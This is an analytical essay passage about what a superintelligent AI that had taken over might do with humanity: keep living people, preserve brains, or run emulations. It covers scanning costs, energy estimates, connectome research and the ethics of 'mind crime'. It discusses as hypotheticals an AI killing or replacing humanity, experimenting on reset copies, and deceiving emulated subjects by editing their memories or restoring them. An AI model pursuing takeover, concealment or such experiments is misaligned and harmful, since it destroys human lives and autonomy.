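An AI that could not check its model against free people might keep the people themselves in another form. It could preserve their brains, scan the brains and store the scans, or run the scans as emulations, programs that reproduce a particular brain in enough detail to behave as its owner would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a behavioural model, using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

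The AI could preserve brains and genomes, store brain scans, run emulations whenever it had a question, keep a small living population, or keep all of humanity. These options are ordered roughly from least to most resources needed, but the place of emulations is uncertain because running one might take less energy than a living person uses, or more than a city does.

### Preserved brains and stored scans

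Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that preserved brains and digital records might satisfy an AI interested in its own history. They also allow for "exotic scenarios" in which it occasionally runs emulations of humans under controlled conditions. They expect most such endings to be unhappy, and think the AI would more likely kill everyone.

Genomes would be the easiest thing to keep. A human genome has about three billion letters and fits into less than a gigabyte, so one or two large data centres could hold the genomes of everyone alive, and the AI could grow new people from them later. But machines would have to raise the first of these people, so the species would survive without any of its existing societies.

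A brain scan takes up far more room. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of one human brain, detailed enough to show every connection between nerve cells, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a seventh of the world's digital storage in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling later analysis. The wiring diagram that software extracts from the images is even smaller, at a few petabytes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post whose author made many of its rough estimates with the AI model Claude. At three petabytes each, the diagrams of 10,000 people would take up about 0.2% of the world's storage, and those of eight billion people would need about 1,500 times the world's total.

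Making the scans would cost more than storing them. Scanning destroys the brain, because machines cut it into about 1.2 million blocks, then swell, stain and photograph each one. The forum post estimates that scanning one brain would take 16,000 microscopes a full year, using faster optics than anyone has yet combined with the method, and would cost at least a billion dollars. At that price, scanning everyone alive would cost about 70,000 times what the world economy now produces in a year.

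A superintelligence would no doubt find shortcuts, but the post's author doubts that it could avoid cutting up the brain, because no known method reads a living brain in nearly enough detail. It also could not speed up every step, since nerve cells grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and it would want to test its methods on a mouse before destroying a human brain. The author therefore expects that even a superintelligence would need about a year, possibly longer, to produce its first human emulation.

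### Whether a young AI would keep people until it could copy them

In his essay *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin (2021), who studies risks to human survival, tries to persuade a hostile AI that keeping humans would serve its own goals. He puts the value of people's atoms to it at less than one part in ten billion, and argues that it could use a millionth of its resources on humanity with little loss. He also points out that an AI that spares people can still kill them later but can't reverse the decision once it has killed them, and one of his headings is "Kill us in reversible way".

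In an online discussion of these ideas, a defender of the argument said that an AI gains less from killing people as it expands. The gain is very high during the takeover and still high while the AI takes planets apart to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. Once the shell is finished, sparing the Earth means leaving a hole in it, which gives up about a trillionth of the AI's resources. That fraction becomes far smaller once the AI has spread through the galaxy. Scanning brains would take a lot of resources for a young AI, so it might have to keep people alive at first. By the time it could scan them easily, it would have little use for their atoms.

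A trillionth of the Sun's output would meet humanity's present energy needs about 20 times over, but it is too little if the AI means to leave the Earth as it is. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which is several hundred times more. A trillionth would not keep the oceans warm or the forests growing.

A critic in the discussion objected that the AI should care about its absolute loss, not the fraction of its resources it gives up. A larger AI could do more with the same matter, so it would lose more by giving that matter up. Whether the critic or the defender is right depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wanted as many gold atoms as possible would lose the same number by sparing the Earth, however much it already owned. But if an AI's knowledge grows only with the logarithm of its resources, as it does when learning about a fixed law, it loses almost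 no knowledge by giving up a two-billionth of them. The defender's argument therefore works best for an AI that values knowledge.

The critic's second objection was that a large AI would lose little by wiping people out if it first stored everyone's genome and brain wiring diagram, which the critic estimated would take a few yottabytes. At three petabytes per brain, the total would be closer to 24 yottabytes, but an AI with a Dyson sphere could easily store that much. The critic compared wiping out people to wiping out bacteria, where nothing is lost if one can recreate whatever they might have provided.

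The defender suggested a compromise, a space station with an apartment for each person. This would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, a billionth of the Earth's volume. The critic replied that freezing people or impregnating their brains with plastic would take fewer resources, and that even a young AI could do either.

Because preserving brains takes few resources, an AI would not need to keep people alive until scanning became practical. But a young AI would not yet know whether its preserved brains contained everything it needed. According to the forum post, researchers understand how a nerve cell responds to a signal within milliseconds much better than how connections strengthen, weaken and grow over hours and days. These slower changes are hard to study because the microscopes that show individual connections destroy the tissue, so researchers can't image the same connection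 twice. If an AI froze everyone and then found that it had lost some crucial molecule, it would have no living people left to start again with. It would be safer to keep some people alive, thousands at most, until it had built a working emulation and compared the emulation with them.

### How much energy an emulation would need

A resting adult gives off about 100 watts. People also use energy for heating, transport and industry. The world consumes about 20 terawatts in total, or about 2,400 watts for each of its eight billion people.

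Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020, which the forum post quotes, was that a computer could match the brain with about 10¹⁵ operations a second. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, put the Chinese machine LineShine first in June 2026. It does 52 billion operations a second for each watt it draws, so one brain would need

10¹⁵ ÷ (5.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 19,000 watts

or as much as eight people use.

Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, and reproducing one particular brain may take much more. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a 2008 roadmap for the field by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters. The forum post starts from a model that divides each nerve cell into five parts, which would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second to run in real time. The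 author thinks 10¹⁸ or somewhat fewer would be enough if the program updated a connection only when a signal arrived.

The table applies LineShine's efficiency to each figure. The last column shows how long an emulation could run each year on the energy one living person uses.

| Operations a second | Power | Living people using the same power | Running time on one person's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
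| 10¹⁵ | 19 kilowatts | 8 | 46 days a year |
| 10¹⁸ | 19 megawatts | 8,000 | 66 minutes a year |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 270 megawatts | 112,000 | 5 minutes a year |
| 10³⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ watts | 8 quadrillion | 4 nanoseconds a year |

How the energy use of an emulation compares with that of a living person depends on how much detail the emulation is assumed to need. At the top of the range, one emulation would need about a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so observing the living person would take far less energy. In the middle of the range, an AI could spare the energy to run an emulation for an hour to answer a question, but observing someone for a lifetime would take much less energy if the person were alive. A compound of 10,000 people would use 24 megawatts, little more than one emulation running continuously at 10¹⁸ operations a second.

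At the bottom of the range, the type of arithmetic matters too. LineShine's figure is for very precise arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ less precise operations a second when multiplying large tables of numbers, so it would match Carlsmith's estimate on less than a third of one person's energy. But according to the forum post, detailed brain models can't use the circuits that make the chip so fast. Without them, the chip is about 15 times slower.

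The comparison with the body's 100 watts makes living people look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out the land needed to grow their food. A good wheat field yields about 0.3 watts of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year, so feeding one person on wheat takes about 300 square metres. A solar farm on the same land might produce three kilowatts of electricity, enough to run several H100s. If Carlsmith's figure were enough to emulate a person, even an AI that gave people nothing but bread might do better to emulate them.

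If an AI let people live naturally on Earth, it would give up sunlight as well as the food and fuel they use. About 21 megawatts of sunlight reach the Earth for each person. If the AI could turn a fifth of that into electricity, it could run about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second per person at LineShine's efficiency. If emulating a person takes fewer operations than that, emulating everyone would use less energy than the AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone.

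All of this assumes present hardware, and a superintelligence would surely build better. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that does what a brain does on that much power is physically possible. Better hardware would move every row of the table in the AI's favour, but not by enough in the last row, where hardware would have to improve by a factor of about 10^16 before an emulation used no more energy than a person does now.

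### How far researchers have got

Nobody has yet emulated a whole animal. According to the forum post, the most advanced simulation of one as of 2026 is of the tiny worm *C. elegans*. It reproduces basic movements but cannot learn, although researchers have had a complete map of the worm's nervous system for nearly four decades. The fruit fly's nervous system is much larger. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains more than 166,000 nerve cells and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of nerve cells.

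A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, reported running a female fly's wiring as an untrained network of simple model nerve cells inside a simulated body. The simulated fly found 95% of 32 smell sources placed behind walls. When the team shuffled the connections but kept the number per cell the same, the fly found 18%.

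Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the setup and traced the navigation, which had seemed to come from the fly's own wiring, to a rule that the researchers had written by hand. The network contributed only one number, a measure of how attractive the smell was. In Muñoz Arias's own simulations, the wiring produced reflexes, such as extending the mouthparts to sugar and resisting a push on a leg, but it could not make the fly walk on six legs or keep it stable in flight. Minnick's team had shown that the wiring affects behaviour, but not that the wiring alone produces it.

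Lifelike behaviour may be even weaker evidence that an emulation is accurate. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a simulated fly body controlled by the wiring of a worm's nervous system. The researchers trained a separate program to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the result walked very much like a fly. An AI that judged its human emulations only by whether they seemed human could also mistake an inaccurate emulation for an accurate one.

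The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre and about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million nerve cells. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues mention an AI system that speeds up the correction 84-fold on good images. If it did the same for a whole brain, the cost of correction would fall to between $80 million and $250 million.

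The human equivalent also covers a cubic millimetre, in which researchers have fully checked about a hundred cells. Human-sized simulations exist, but they don't emulate any particular person. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion model nerve cells with 100 trillion connections on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. They drew the connections at random, within limits set by brain scans far too coarse to show individual cells. The connections never changed, so the model could not learn.

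This run also suggests that the energy table underestimates the energy needed. Those nodes would draw about 34 megawatts at the rate in the TOP500 test, as much power as 14,000 people use. Yet the simulation sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which would take half a megawatt by the table's calculation. Much of the work in simulating a brain is moving signals between processors and fetching connections from memory, while the arithmetic takes comparatively little energy.

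The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that emulating a whole fly or young zebrafish would take three to eight years, and a human a few decades. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a more ambitious project to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, though doubts remain about whether it is feasible or useful. These forecasts are for human researchers with human budgets, so they are a poor guide to how long a superintelligence would need, except where the work has to wait for cells to grow.

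### Copies, resets and exact control groups

An AI might prefer emulations to living people, even if emulations took more resources to maintain, because it could copy them. An ordinary trial can't show how a drug affects one particular woman, but the AI could copy her emulation, give the drug to one copy, and compare the two. Identical twins are a poor substitute because they have had different experiences since birth.

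Copying people would also let the AI run much smaller experiments. Suppose the length of people's sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and a treatment adds ten minutes on average. A trial with separate groups would need about 570 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the AI treated one copy of each person and left another untreated, it could measure the effect on each person directly. If that effect had a standard deviation of ten minutes, and nothing else differed between the copies, the AI would need about ten people for the same chance of detecting it.

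The AI could also reset emulations. A living person who had been through a famine would still be affected by it in the next experiment, but the AI could restore an emulation to its state before the famine. It could then try a shorter famine, or the same one with a different neighbour, as often as it liked.

Emulation would have a limited speed advantage over real life, because a brain model has to update every cell about 10,000 times per simulated second, and all the processors must finish one step before any can start the next. According to the forum post's estimate, present chips could run a detailed emulation at up to five times real speed, but probably not at ten. At five times, the AI could see how people's grandchildren grow up in ten years instead of fifty. To do so, it would have to emulate children being born and growing up, which takes much more than a scan of an adult.

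The AI would also learn a great deal about one woman from a million copies of her, but very little about people in general. For that, it would have to scan a varied sample of people, so it would no longer avoid the work of repeated scanning.

### The world an emulation lives in

An emulated brain needs something to see, hear and act on, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it also needs a copy of its owner's body. Some researchers think a faithful emulation does, because people's skills fit the length and weight of their limbs and because hormones constantly affect mood and drives. Others reply that people who lose limbs or receive artificial hearing remain themselves, so an adequate body would do. An adequate body seems good enough for an AI that only wanted to know whether a man remembered his childhood, but the hormones would matter if it wanted to know how he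 would behave when hungry, tired or in love.

The AI would also have to give an emulated person somewhere to live, so the question about living conditions would remain. An emulation in an empty white room would be worse off than a person in a compound, and would probably behave very strangely. To see ordinary behaviour, the AI would have to simulate an ordinary town, with the mixture of situations that representative design requires.

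The AI could simulate the weather and the buildings roughly, since nobody examines every detail. An emulated person's neighbours would be harder to simulate. Simple programs would be no more useful for studying a town than artificial people would be in a real one, and using emulations instead would multiply the power needed. Eight million living people use about 19 gigawatts. Emulating that many would take about 150 gigawatts at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, and 150 terawatts at 10¹⁸, which is nearly eight times what all of humanity uses now.

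A simulated world also contains only what its maker put into it. If the AI left out something as important as the microbes that laboratory mice lacked, it could find the omission only by comparing its simulated town with a real one. It could use historical records, but these would omit anything nobody had thought to record.

Emulating people would make concealment easier in some ways. If a simulated astronomer noticed something wrong with the stars, the AI could restore her to her state a week earlier and correct the stars. But everyone it scanned after the takeover would remember the takeover. To study people who had never heard of the AI, it would have to alter their memories without changing anything else about them, or have scanned them before they learned of it. Otherwise its subjects would suspect that they were in a computer, and emulated people, like anyone else, can behave differently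 when they think they are being observed.

Small errors could also build up. The forum post compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to a person on a long course of a drug, who is recognisable but changed in mood, memory and personality. This might not matter in a short simulation, but after a simulated century the AI could be studying a society of people unlike any who ever lived. Without a living population for comparison, it might not find out.

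### Emulated subjects as persons

The more faithful an emulation is, the better it can replace a living subject, and the more likely it is to be a person. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of such minds. He imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to understand human psychology, exposes them to different conditions, and destroys them once it has nothing more to learn from them, as scientists do with laboratory rats.

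Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. Many think consciousness depends on what a brain does, not what it is made of. David Chalmers has defended this view by imagining that surgeons replace a man's nerve cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The man would behave as before, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that his experience could fade without his noticing. John Searle disagreed, arguing that simulating a brain no more produces consciousness than simulating a storm makes anyone wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, also deny that an ordinary computer could be conscious, whatever program it ran.

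Asking an emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because a faithful emulation of a woman who believes she is conscious would say that it was, whether or not this was true. The problem is less serious for behavioural models, which imitate what people say without reproducing what goes on in their brains.

An AI that cared only about data would have no reason to care whether emulations are conscious, but people judging the outcome would. If emulations are not conscious, an AI that replaced humanity with them would have ended all human experience, and its later experiments would hurt nobody. If they are conscious, those experiments could have a very large number of victims. At Carlsmith's figure, the energy humanity uses now would run about a billion emulations on hardware like LineShine's, or 28 billion on H100s at their fastest.

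Resetting emulated people would also make cruelty easier to overlook. Suppose the AI restores the same woman to the same morning a thousand times and lets her starve in a different way each time. If emulations are people, a thousand people have starved to death, even though the stored copy remembers none of it and shows no harm.

An AI that experimented secretly on living people would have some reason to be gentle, since harsh experiments would use up its subjects and might reveal what it was doing. With emulations, it could fix both problems by reloading the stored copy.
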